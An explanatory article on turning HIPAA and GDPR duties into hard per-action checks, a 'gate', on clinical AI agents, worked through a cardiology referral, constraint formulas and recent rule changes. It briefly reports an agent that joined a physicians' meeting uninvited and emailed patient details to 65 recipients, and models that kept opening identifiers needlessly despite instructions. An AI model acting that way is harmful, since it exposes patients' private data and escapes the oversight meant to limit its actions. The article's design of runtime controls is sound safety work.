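# Encoding legal and privacy obligations as hard per-action constraints on clinical AI

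## What does it mean to make a privacy rule a hard constraint on every action?

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence to advise clinicians and, increasingly, to do clerical and clinical work for them. Clinical decision support software gives a clinician patient-specific recommendations or risk estimates, such as a warning that two drugs interact, and the clinician decides what to do. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools, such as a record search or a messaging service, to complete a task. In a hospital, those tools connect to the electronic health record, which holds patients' charts. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) describes agents that retrieve laboratory results, manage medication orders and update records, and that decide while running whether to open identifiable patient information.

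Most published research still concerns AI that gives advice. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies of medical agents from October 2023 to June 2025. Question answering and decision support were among the most common functions, while about 59% of the studies did not implement treatment planning or prescription. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) surveys healthcare assistants that transcribe visits, draft notes and discharge instructions, and look up guidelines, but leave the final clinical decision to a person. Health organisations are nonetheless already using agents. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reported that 28% of them had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them, based on a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a digital security company.

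An AI system's work can be divided into actions, which are single steps that can be allowed or blocked, such as reading a record, sending a message, or issuing a recommendation. Privacy law governs many of these actions. The main laws are the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) at the federal level in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union. One proposal for keeping clinical AI within such laws is to write the legal duties as tests a machine can run and block any action that fails one.

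### Who bears the duties

Neither law puts duties on software. HIPAA binds covered entities. *§ 160.102 Applicability*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), lists three kinds: health plans, health care clearinghouses (firms that convert health data into standard electronic formats), and providers who send health information electronically in certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. They must guard protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable health information that they or their contractors hold. A contractor that handles PHI for a covered entity is a business associate. According to HHS, the US health department, the two need a written contract setting out what the business associate will do, and the business associate is also directly liable under some HIPAA rules. An organisation that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate has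 no HIPAA duties.

A company that supplies a hospital with an agent will usually be a business associate. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) advises that any vendor that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI needs a business associate contract. At the 43rd National HIPAA Summit, the head of the HHS office that enforces HIPAA said the law's Security Rule, which covers safeguards for electronic data, should apply to AI as it does to any other technology (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

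The GDPR splits responsibility between a controller, which determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A hospital that decides to have an agent draft its referral letters is the controller, and the vendor that runs the agent on its instructions is the processor. Hospital staff are neither, since employees process data, in the European Commission's words, to fulfil the organisation's "tasks as data controller". Under Article 28 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a processor that starts to determine the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. A vendor that used the hospital's letters to train its own product would probably become a controller in this way. The European Data Protection Board's *Data controller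 or data processor* adds that a controller is liable for its processor's compliance as well as its own.

When a machine check goes wrong, the hospital or the vendor is still responsible, because installing the check does not transfer their duties to the machine.

### A cardiology referral

One example will serve throughout. An agent at a clinic prepares a cardiology referral for a patient whose record also holds psychotherapy notes. It could take any of these actions:

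1. read the medication list;
2. read the whole chart;
3. read the psychotherapy notes;
4. send a summary to the cardiologist;
5. send a summary to the insurer;
6. store a copy of the summary.

Under the GDPR, every one of these actions counts as "processing", which *CHAPTER I General provisions* defines to include retrieval, consultation, storage and disclosure by transmission. Under HIPAA, much depends on an action's category, and eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* defines the categories. "Treatment" includes referring a patient from one provider to another, which covers the summary for the cardiologist. Sending a summary to the insurer so that the clinic can collect its fee counts as "payment", where other rules apply.

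The definition of psychotherapy notes covers only a mental health professional's notes on the contents of a counselling session, and only if the professional keeps them separate from the rest of the medical record. "The whole chart" therefore means everything except those notes. The definition excludes medication prescription and monitoring, along with any summary of diagnosis, symptoms or treatment plan. This matters to a cardiologist because some antidepressants can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the prescription appears in the medication list even if the agent may not open the notes.

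### The permitted set

Write *a* for an action and *h* for the history, which is everything on record up to that moment: earlier actions, consents, roles and patient data. A test $c_i$ takes the history and a proposed action and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a fail. The permitted set contains the actions that pass every test:

$$A(h) = \{a : c_i(h,a) = 0 \text{ for every } i\}$$

The system may pick whichever member of $A(h)$ looks most useful, but usefulness does not affect which actions are in the set. Each test is therefore a hard per-action constraint, meaning that every action must pass it before the system carries it out, whatever the benefit. The component that runs the tests, called the gate, allows a proposed action, blocks it, or passes it to a person. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes this division of labour for medicine, in which an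 agent may suggest the next step and a separate software layer determines whether the step is permitted, what evidence it needs and when a clinician must intervene.

Suppose the clinic adopts three tests, much simpler than real law would require. An action fails the notes test if it opens psychotherapy notes without the patient's signed authorisation on record. It fails the recipient test if it sends a message about the patient to someone the referral order does not name. It fails the storage test if it places a copy with a company that has no contract with the clinic. Suppose that one morning the patient has signed nothing, the order names only the cardiologist, and the agent's working folder sits with an uncontracted cloud service. The permitted set then consists of reading the medication list, reading the whole chart, and sending a summary to the cardiologist. Each of the other actions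 fails one test. If the patient signs an authorisation at noon, reading the notes enters the permitted set, although nobody has edited a test.

History can also shrink the set. The clinic might add a test that blocks outgoing messages once the agent has opened the notes in the same session. The cardiologist's summary, which would have passed an hour earlier, then has to wait for a person. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that ordinary access-control software handles this badly because it evaluates each request independently of the rest of the session. We write $c_i(h,a)$ rather than $c_i(a)$ because the result can depend on the history $h$ as well as the action $a$.

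The tests need maintenance. In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat regulatory constraints as fixed while an AI system works through a problem, an assumption that is reasonable for one task but wrong over several years. Alder (2026) reported in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* that HHS issued a final rule in November 2026, nearly six years after proposing it. The rule changes the HIPAA Privacy Rule to support care coordination and strengthen people's rights to their own information. Hughes (2026) reported in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* that patients will get their records faster. A clinic that wrote its tests that summer has to check them against the new rule.

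### What a soft constraint would allow

Xu and colleagues call a constraint hard if it is mandatory, and soft if it guides decisions but allows exceptions or can be balanced against other considerations. They give a statutory privacy requirement as an example of a constraint that may be hard, and advice from an optional clinical handbook as an example of a soft one. In systems that optimise a numerical objective, soft constraints usually take one of two mathematical forms.

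One is a penalty. Let $U(h,a)$ be the estimated benefit of an action, and let the system choose the action that maximises

$$U(h,a) - \lambda \sum_i c_i(h,a)$$

where λ is the price of failing a test. With λ = 10, an action that fails one test still wins if its benefit exceeds that of the best clean alternative by more than 10. The natural reply is to raise the price. If no two actions ever differ in benefit by more than some amount *R*, then any λ above *R* ranks every clean action over every violation, and the penalty picks what the hard constraint would have picked. But somebody has to know *R*, and a learned estimate of benefit can come out absurdly high on an odd case. The two also part ways when no action passes. The penalty still selects something, the least bad violation on offer, while the permitted set is empty and the system has to stop. Designers can keep the set from emptying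 by counting "do nothing and call a person" as an action, though waiting may harm a patient or miss a legal deadline.

The other form is a limit on the expected total of violations over a period:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_i(h_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

If an agent makes 2,000 record accesses a day under a limit of 0.1%, then *d* is 2, and the system stays within its limit while making two unlawful accesses every day, about 730 a year. Because the limit applies to an average, it also allows a day with ten if enough other days have none. A hard constraint uses the same formula with *d* = 0, which allows no unlawful accesses at all. Each test returns 0 or 1, so the expected total can be zero only if the probability of any failure is zero.

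A limit on a total makes sense when the total matters, as with the number of alerts a doctor has to read in a shift. An unlawful look at a chart wrongs that particular patient, and 1,998 lawful accesses to other charts don't undo the wrong.

A real gate will still make mistakes. It can let through an action it should block (a false allow) or block one it should let through (a false deny). A badly built gate could easily produce two false allows a day, as many as the 0.1% limit permits. Under a hard constraint, people must treat each one as a fault to find and repair, whereas under the limit both are acceptable and nobody has a reason to investigate them.

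### Why people want the constraint to be hard

The moral argument for a hard constraint is that some harms should not be traded against benefits. If privacy violations are only penalized, someone must decide how much clinical benefit, or worse, how much convenience for the clinic, justifies a loss of privacy, and the patient never agreed to that trade-off. Disclosure is also hard to reverse. If an insurer reads about a patient's therapy sessions, the agent cannot undo that by behaving well afterward.

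This argument is weaker because the law itself requires some trade-offs. Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design, and tells controllers to take into account the state of the art, the cost of implementation and the risks to people. Whoever writes a hard test for a duty like that has to decide how to balance those factors. This is still better than leaving the agent to weigh them in the middle of a task, since a named person does it beforehand and others can read and dispute the result.

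The practical case for a hard constraint is stronger, because a deterministic test always gives the same answer to the same history and action, so engineers can try it on thousands of invented cases before any patient is involved. Written instructions to a language model don't guarantee consistent behavior. Lee and colleagues found that stricter instructions reduced needless access to identifiers in several models but did not end it. Speed is not a major obstacle to using a hard constraint. In Tallam's trial implementation, the component that decides on each action took less than ten microseconds, although the test did not include a live agent.

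A check can also record each proposed action, the tests it ran and the outcome. This record can help a controller meet Article 24 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that their processing complies with the Regulation. A penalty in a model's training objective produces no comparable record of why the agent opened one chart and not another.

### What must hold for the idea to work

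A duty can become a hard per-action constraint only if it meets all four conditions; otherwise it needs another safeguard.

A duty can be a hard constraint on every action only if it applies to individual actions, as a ban on opening certain notes does. Article 35 of the GDPR requires controllers, in high-risk cases, to assess the risks of a new kind of processing before it begins. That duty can't be a per-action constraint, because no single read or message fulfils it. The gate can sometimes still check part of such a duty. For example, the clinic's managers have to sign the contract with a storage vendor, but the storage test can look up whether they did.

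The terms of the duty must also be decidable from the system's data. The system can check whether a document is in the separate psychotherapy file, but deciding whether a referral needs the whole chart takes clinical judgement, which makes "need" a subjective term here. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard limits many uses and disclosures of PHI to what the purpose needs, but Lee and colleagues point out that it exempts treatment and that organisations apply it through staff roles, not request by request. They therefore describe a necessity check on each tool call as a stricter rule that an institution may impose on its agents, not as a legal test.

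Even a decidable test fails if the facts it needs are not available when it runs. A patient may have withdrawn an authorisation by telephone an hour ago, and the receptionist has not entered it yet. The cardiologist's address in the directory may belong to a practice that closed last year. In either case, the gate applies the right rule to outdated records and allows an action it should block, without signalling any doubt.

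Finally, the gate must check every action. Computer security has long called this complete mediation. Tallam extends it from each access to each step of an agent's work, and adds that an action may proceed only if the controls explicitly approve it. Hospitals are some way from this. In the Imprivata survey, 72% of health industry leaders said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. Bettelheim also describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which a transcription agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. A gate in front of the health record would have had nothing to check, because the agent got its information from the meeting and sent it by email.

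## Which HIPAA and GDPR duties apply to a single action?

Even a gate that checks every action can enforce only duties that apply to individual actions, and many duties in HIPAA and the GDPR do not. The two laws contain five kinds of duty: permissions for a particular use or disclosure, limits on how much information it may involve, deadlines, duties about how an organisation runs itself, and restrictions on fully automated decisions.

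### Permission for one use or disclosure

Under HIPAA's Privacy Rule, a covered entity or business associate may not use or disclose PHI unless the rule permits or requires it (45 CFR 164.502(a)). The organisation needs the patient's authorisation unless the purpose is treatment, payment or health care operations, or an express exception applies (Groom Law Group, *Reproductive Health Care New HIPAA Restrictions Compliance Checklist*, 2024). "Health care operations" means running the organisation, and includes quality reviews, staff training and audits.

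An action must pass every test in a gate, but it needs only one permission. Let $p_j(h,a)$ equal 1 when permission *j* covers action *a* given the history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The whole ban is then one test:

$$c_{\text{perm}}(h,a) = 1 - \max_j p_j(h,a)$$

The action fails only if no permission covers it. Forgetting a permission therefore blocks some lawful actions, but writing one too broadly allows unlawful ones, so the wording of each $p_j$ deserves more care than the length of the list.

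Section 164.506 sets out the everyday permissions, which depend on whose purpose the information serves. A clinic may use PHI for its own treatment, payment and operations. It may also disclose PHI for another provider's treatment, or for the payment activities of another provider or covered entity. It may disclose PHI for another covered entity's operations only if both organisations have or had a relationship with the patient, the information concerns that relationship, and the purpose is on a short list that includes quality assessment and fraud detection.

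A gate can look up the recipient and the relationship but cannot observe the purpose. Of two identical messages to the same insurer, one may be a claim for payment, which needs no authorisation, and the other a paid-for marketing lead, which does. Asking the agent to declare its purpose adds little, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will declare the wrong one. A link to something a person created, such as a referral order or a claim number, is better evidence of purpose, though still indirect.

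An authorisation under § 164.508 is easier to check because the regulation prescribes its contents. The document must describe the information, name who may disclose it and who may receive it, state the purpose, give an expiry date or event, and carry a signature and date. Software can compare nearly all of these with a proposed action. A patient can revoke the authorisation only in writing, so a phone call to the clinic does not revoke it. Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, by contrast, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

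Psychotherapy notes need the patient's authorisation even for most treatment, with narrow exceptions in § 164.508(a)(2). The therapist who wrote the notes may use them for treatment, the organisation may use them in its own supervised mental health training or to defend itself if the patient sues, and a few official disclosures are allowed, such as to a coroner. A cardiology referral therefore can't include the notes without authorisation, because the treatment exception covers only use by the therapist who wrote them.

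Section 164.512 adds twelve groups of disclosures that need no authorisation, from public health reports to workers' compensation. Some depend on facts that a system may hold, such as a court order, while others depend on someone's state of mind. For example, to warn of a serious and imminent threat, the organisation must believe in good faith that the disclosure is necessary. Because this belief is subjective, a gate can only confirm that an authorised person has recorded it.

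Courts can also remove the legal conditions that a check enforces. A 2024 rule, described in Groom Law Group's checklist, required a signed attestation from the person requesting records before certain disclosures about reproductive health care. This requirement was nearly ideal for a per-action check because the attestation was either on file or not. A federal court in Texas vacated most of the rule in June 2025, in *Purl v. HHS*, and any clinic that had built the check had to remove it. State law adds a further complication because HIPAA generally gives way to stricter state privacy laws.

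The GDPR requires two permissions to process health data. Article 6 lists six legal bases for processing personal data, among them consent, a contract, a legal obligation and a public task. Article 9 bans processing health data unless one of ten conditions applies. Hospitals usually rely on Article 9(2)(h), which covers diagnosis and care on the basis of law or a contract with a health professional. Under that condition, someone bound by professional secrecy must do the processing or be responsible for it. The EU Court of Justice confirmed in 2023, in case C-667/21, that a controller relying on Article 9(2)(h) also needs an Article 6 basis.

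The controller chooses these bases in advance for each purpose, rather than for each action, and tells patients what they are. A gate can therefore check whether an action belongs to a purpose on the controller's register, and whether a named clinician is responsible for the task. A lawyer has to judge whether the register is legally correct.

### How much information may the action involve?

A permitted action can still involve too much information. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, in § 164.502(b), requires reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what the purpose needs. Its main exemption covers only some treatment activities, so the common summary "treatment is exempt" is wrong, and the error matters for agents that read charts.

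The exemption covers disclosures to a health care provider for treatment and requests by a health care provider for treatment, but not uses. HIPAA defines a use as occurring within the organisation that holds the information, and a disclosure as a release outside it. If the cardiologist asks the clinic for the whole chart to treat the patient, both the request and the clinic's reply are exempt, but if a nurse at the clinic opens the same chart to treat the same patient, the standard applies.

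Five other exemptions cover:

- uses by, or disclosures to, the patient;
- anything done under an authorisation;
- disclosures to HHS for enforcement;
- uses and disclosures that the law requires;
- those needed to comply with the HIPAA regulations themselves.

For internal uses, § 164.514(d)(2) requires the organisation to identify which people or classes of people in its workforce need PHI, which categories they need and under what conditions, and then to make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. Section 164.514(d)(5) forbids using an entire medical record unless the organisation has specifically justified needing all of it. A hospital can write this justification for its doctors once, in a policy, without repeating it for each patient.

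An agent does not fit neatly into this scheme, because software is not a member of the workforce. Giving an agent that prepares referrals its own narrow role comes closer to the purpose of the standard than the easier option of letting it inherit the access of whoever started it. A nurse's role, for example, is broad because nurses do many different jobs, while this agent does only one. An ordinary access-control system can enforce the narrower role.

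The case for a narrow role is stronger when a business associate runs the agent on its own servers, because the clinic then discloses PHI to that company whenever the agent reads a chart. The company is not a health care provider, so on the text of § 164.502(b)(2) the treatment exemption does not cover the transfer.

Disclosures under the minimum necessary standard follow § 164.514(d)(3). The clinic can adopt a fixed protocol for routine disclosures, but unusual ones need individual review against criteria the clinic has set. The clinic may also treat another covered entity's request as the minimum necessary if it is reasonable to do so. A gate can run the protocol and send unusual cases to a person.

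The GDPR's data minimisation principle, Article 5(1)(c), is broader because it has no exemption for treatment. Personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, and this applies to the nurse, the agent and the letter to the cardiologist. A forty-page attachment sent for the same patient and purpose may therefore meet HIPAA's standard but breach the GDPR.

In both systems the practical check is a list. Clinicians decide which fields a given task normally needs, and the gate tests whether the action stays within them:

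$$\text{fields}(a) \subseteq F(\text{cardiology referral})$$

Here *F* might contain medications, allergies, diagnoses, recent blood tests and heart tracings. The test is decidable, but someone must judge what is necessary when choosing *F*. For a patient with an inherited heart condition, the useful document may be a genetics report that is missing from the list. A gate that only allows or blocks would withhold it, so requests outside the list should go to a clinician. The list must also not be too narrow, because Article 5(1)(c) requires data to be "adequate" as well as "limited".

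### Duties with a deadline

HIPAA and the GDPR both set deadlines for responding to a patient who asks for a copy of their record. The version of HIPAA's § 164.524 that organisations must follow until July 2027 allows 30 days, with one 30-day extension. The GDPR allows one month, which the controller can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests. A gate cannot enforce either deadline, because it only checks proposed actions and the violation is a failure to act. It can even cause a violation by blocking the release of the records to the patient.

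HIPAA requires organisations to tell affected patients about a breach without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovering it. A breach counts as discovered on the first day that reasonable diligence would have revealed it, so the 60 days can start before anyone at the clinic notices. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must notify the supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The controller must also tell patients if the risk to them is high. If a check wrongly lets an agent email a patient's chart to a stranger, these duties may begin at that moment, and no later check on the agent's actions will discharge them.

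Only the GDPR gives patients a right to erasure; HIPAA lets them request corrections to a record but not have it deleted. Article 17 of the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay when, for example, the data are no longer necessary for their purpose. Hospitals can usually refuse to erase the chart itself, because national laws require them to keep medical records and Article 17 allows an exception for this. The exception does not cover a working copy of the chart that an agent leaves behind. A gate can block access to data marked for deletion, but a separate process has to delete them.

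### The HIPAA amendments of November 2026

HHS changed several of these duties in a rule published on 19 November 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74848). The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a 3 December report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Organisations then have another 180 days to comply, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026) gives the compliance date as 19 July 2027.

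The rule halves the time for answering a patient's request. Pennic reports that an organisation must respond as soon as practicable and within 15 calendar days, with a single extension of 30 days. The longest lawful wait falls from 60 days to 45. Gayed notes that to use the extension, the organisation must explain the delay in writing within the first 15 days and say when it will finish. If state law sets a shorter period, that period applies.

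Some details of the access right do concern single actions. Organisations may not charge patients for viewing or downloading their electronic records through a portal or a personal health app, so a gate could block any such invoice. The limit on identity checks is harder to automate, because it forbids a check that impedes access when a less burdensome one is practicable, and that depends on the circumstances. HIPAA Path's *HIPAA's 15-Day Access Rule Is an Operational Test*, an AI-written article in a compliance directory, gives a demand for a notarised request as one example of an unreasonable check.

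The most important change for a gate is a new permission. Gayed, who writes for investors, describes a new paragraph, § 164.506(c)(6), that lets covered entities disclose PHI without authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations, providers of home-based care and similar bodies. The disclosure must be for care coordination or case management for an individual. For example, a clinic could tell a housing agency that a diabetic patient keeps missing appointments because of a housing problem. This adds one more $p_j$ to the formula above and enlarges the permitted set.

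The gate could check part of the new test automatically. It could use a directory to confirm that the recipient is a housing agency, and it could reject a spreadsheet covering 400 patients because the permission concerns individuals. Deciding whether a message serves to coordinate care takes judgement. A mistaken disclosure here is also more serious than one between two hospitals, because many of these recipients are not covered entities and HIPAA does not govern what they do with the information afterwards.

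When an insurer coordinates a patient's care, HIPAA treats the work as health care operations, so the treatment exemption from the minimum necessary standard does not apply. The rule that HHS proposed in January 2021 was meant to make it easier to share information for this work. Before the final rule appeared, the law firm Fenwick described the proposal as adding an exception to the standard for care coordination and case management. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, wrote in July that the final rule might include such an exception for disclosures involving health plans.

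Neither forecast shows whether HHS adopted the exception, and neither does the new permission. A permission determines whether information may go to a recipient, while the exception would have removed the limit on how much. Until someone checks the amended text of § 164.502(b)(2), a clinic should keep its test on the amount of information it sends to insurers. The test will hold back some lawful messages if HHS adopted the exception, but removing the test would let unlawful ones through if HHS did not. The cardiologist's summary is unaffected because it was already exempt.

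Fenwick also reported a proposal to replace a "professional judgment" standard with a "good faith belief" standard for disclosures to the family of an incapacitated patient. The change might matter a good deal to a clinician deciding whether to speak to a patient's daughter, but a gate would still have to apply a subjective standard.

Because parts of the rule start on different dates, every test needs a start and an end date. From 19 January 2027, pharmacies that deal directly with patients will no longer have to collect a signature acknowledging the privacy notice, according to *The end of “sign here for HIPAA” is on the horizon* (2026) by NCPA, a pharmacists' association. The 15-day limit becomes binding six months later. According to HIPAA Path, contracts with business associates have a longer transition that can last until 18 January 2028, but it does not extend the 15-day limit when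 the business associate holds the records.

### Duties of the organisation

Much of both laws concerns how an organisation prepares. HIPAA's Security Rule requires an analysis of the risks to electronic PHI (§ 164.308), and both the Security and Privacy Rules require staff training. The GDPR requires controllers to keep records of their processing, secure the data and carry out the impact assessments mentioned earlier.

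A gate cannot perform such duties, but it can check for the documents that some of them produce. The storage test, for example, checks for the vendor contracts that § 164.504(e) and Article 28 require. A gate could also keep an agent switched off until someone has filed an impact assessment. Both checks confirm only that a document exists, so a hurried or mistaken assessment would still pass.

Technical safeguards can be only partly encoded as per-action checks. A gate can check whether an email is encrypted and block it if it isn't. But under HIPAA's current Security Rule encryption is "addressable", which means an organisation must adopt it if that is reasonable and appropriate, or else document why not and use an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. A clinic that blocks every unencrypted email is therefore applying a stricter rule than the regulation requires, which is probably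 wise.

HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025, after reports of large data breaches rose substantially, but the proposal has not become law. *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (Bourque, 2026) cites the US government's website for tracking regulations, which projects that the final rule will be published in July 2027. *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (EHR Association, 2026), from a trade association for makers of electronic health records, adds that the final rule is no longer on the current HHS regulatory agenda.

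One of the association's concerns is that the draft would require encryption consistent with "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming the standards or the sources. A gate can test for a particular encryption method, but someone first has to decide which methods count as prevailing, and revisit that decision when one of them is broken.

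### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only when they are necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises them with safeguards, or when the person gives explicit consent. HIPAA has no equivalent provision.

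Article 22(4) sets a stricter limit for health data. An automated decision may be based on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest under EU or national law, and both cases require suitable safeguards. Article 9(2)(h), the condition hospitals normally rely on to process health data, is not one of these exceptions. A hospital may therefore be allowed to process a patient's data for treatment but not to let software make decisions about the patient on its own.

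The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21, December 2023) made it harder to defend a clinical AI system on the ground that a clinician makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

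The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, Article 22 would not cover the agency, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had not made. The Court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

Suppose the cardiology department ranks referrals by an urgency score. Our patient scores low and waits five months. A cardiologist approves the list each morning, usually without changing it. The European data protection authorities' guidelines, adopted before SCHUFA, give access to health services as an example of something a decision can significantly affect. A five-month wait for a heart patient plausibly qualifies. Under the guidelines, human involvement must also be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. On these facts,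 the urgency score looks a lot like the credit score in SCHUFA.

SCHUFA is an imperfect comparison because it concerned a contract and a score that one company sold to another. If the hospital calculates the score itself, it controls both the calculation and the decision, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. A hospital could also argue that its cardiologists agree with the score because the score is good. But the Court read "decision" broadly and Article 22 is not limited to credit, so a hospital takes a legal risk if it assumes the ruling applies only to banks.

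A gate can enforce part of this by blocking any booking that no cardiologist has approved and any fully automated ranking of patients who have not given explicit consent. It cannot detect whether the cardiologist thought about the case. If the department approves 196 of 200 rankings unchanged, each approval passes the test, and strong reliance on the score shows up only in the overall approval rate. That rate is still ambiguous, because good scores and inattentive doctors both produce agreement. Asking cardiologists to record their own view of some cases before they see the score would help separate the two.

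### When is a record about a patient?

All these duties apply only to identifiable information, and HIPAA's test for that is fairly mechanical. Under § 164.514(b), information stops being PHI if the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and record numbers, and does not actually know that what remains could identify someone. Alternatively, a statistical expert can certify that the risk of re-identification is very small. The organisation may attach a code for re-identifying the patient later if it did not derive the code from the patient's information and does not disclose the key. A gate can search structured fields for the 18 identifiers quite reliably. Free text is harder to check because a letter can identify a patient without naming them, for example by mentioning "the mayor's recent bypass operation".

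Under the GDPR, the duties that apply to an action can depend on who holds the data. *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), decided in September 2025, concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. The board replaced their names with codes that only it could link to people, then sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, objected that the board had not told people that Deloitte might receive their data.

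The Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no means reasonably likely to identify the people concerned. The data were still personal for the board, which held the key. The board's duty to tell people about recipients arose when it collected the data, and had to be judged from the board's position. The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, which uses the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

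A clinic that replaces names with codes but keeps the key must still run its own checks, because for the clinic the summary is still health data and sending it is still processing. The company that receives it may have fewer duties, or none, depending on what else it holds. A test for "personal data" must therefore specify which party it is for, and testing for the recipient may require facts that the clinic does not have.

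In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The draft would write the holder-dependent approach into the definition of personal data, reword Article 22, require controllers to report a breach only when the risk is high, and give them 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text, so clinics should change their tests only when an adopted text starts to apply.

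The European Health Data Space regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/327, entered into force in March 2025 and generally applies from March 2027. Patients' rights over the shared electronic data apply from March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and from March 2031 for images, test results and discharge reports. They include a right to restrict health professionals' access to all or part of the data. A gate could enforce this right well because the patient's choice would be recorded for particular data.

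### The referral under both laws

Take the six actions at a US clinic under HIPAA and at a European clinic under the GDPR, with a vendor's agent in each.

Reading the medication list is the easy case, and both gates allow it. Under HIPAA it is a use for treatment, and a sensible role for referral preparation would include access to medications. Under the GDPR the clinic relies on its Article 6 basis and on Article 9(2)(h), and a cardiologist needs to know what the patient takes.

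Reading the whole chart passed the three simple tests described earlier because none of them limited the amount of information. HIPAA permits the purpose, but the clinic must have justified giving this role access to the entire record. A doctor's role may well have that justification, while a referral agent's probably should not. The GDPR's data minimisation principle leads to a similar result, since a skin biopsy from 2009 is unlikely to matter. Because the agent may not know what is relevant until it has looked, it could begin with the list of diagnoses and the document titles, then request individual documents.

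HIPAA and the GDPR treat the psychotherapy notes differently. HIPAA requires a signed authorisation because someone other than the therapist who wrote the notes is using them, so the US gate can apply a clear rule. The GDPR has no separate category for such notes. They are health data like the rest of the chart, and Article 9(2)(h) could in principle cover them. The European clinic has to rely on data minimisation and any stricter national rules on medical secrecy, which Article 9(4) allows. Its gate should block the notes by default and let a clinician make an exception.

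Under HIPAA, sending the summary to the cardiologist is a disclosure to a provider for treatment, so it needs no authorisation and is exempt from the minimum necessary standard. The GDPR also permits the disclosure but limits its contents to what the cardiologist needs, so only the GDPR check is legally required to cover the contents of the message.

The summary for the insurer failed the clinic's recipient test because the referral order named only the cardiologist. That test is stricter than HIPAA, which permits disclosures for payment, subject to the minimum necessary standard. But if the patient has paid for a service in full and asks the clinic not to tell the insurer about it, the clinic must agree under § 164.522(a)(1)(vi), unless the law requires the disclosure. A gate can check the payment and the request exactly. In Europe, whether the clinic may send the summary depends heavily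 on national law and on whether the insurer is public or private, so a vendor selling one product across the EU would need a separate test for each country.

Storing a copy with a cloud company requires a contract under both laws. Under HHS guidance, HIPAA requires this contract even if the files are encrypted and the company has no key. The GDPR adds conditions if the data leave the European Economic Area, so the European gate must check the server's location as well as the contract. The GDPR's storage limitation principle also requires that the copy be deleted when the referral is finished, unless there is a reason to keep it, but no gate can ensure that someone deletes it.

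### The duties and what an action check can express

| Duty | Provisions | Kind | Can an action check express it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use or disclose PHI only for a permitted purpose | 45 CFR 164.502(a), 164.506 | Permission | Yes, if reliable records show the purpose |
| Obtain authorisation for psychotherapy notes | 164.508(a)(2) | Permission | Yes, if the notes are in a separate file |
| Disclose in the public interest only on set conditions | 164.512 | Permission | Partly; some conditions depend on a belief |
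| Withhold self-paid services from the insurer on request | 164.522(a)(1)(vi) | Permission | Yes |
| Have a legal basis and a condition for using health data | GDPR Articles 6 and 9 | Permission | Partly; it can look up a basis chosen beforehand |
| Limit PHI to the minimum necessary | 164.502(b), 164.514(d) | Proportion | Partly, through roles and fixed lists |
| Minimise personal data | GDPR Article 5(1)(c) | Proportion | Partly, through fixed lists, including for treatment |
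| Give patients their records on time | 164.524; GDPR Articles 12 and 15 | Deadline | No, though it can block a prohibited fee |
| Report breaches on time | 164.404–164.410; GDPR Articles 33 and 34 | Deadline | No |
| Erase data | GDPR Article 17 | Deadline | No, though it can block further use |
| Analyse risks and assess impact | 164.308(a)(1); GDPR Article 35 | Organisation | No, though it can require a document on file |
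| Have contracts with vendors | 164.502(e), 164.504(e); GDPR Article 28 | Organisation | Partly; it can confirm that a contract exists |
| Train staff | 164.308(a)(5), 164.530(b) | Organisation | No |
| Restrict solely automated decisions | GDPR Article 22 | Automated decisions | Partly; it can require approval but not real review |

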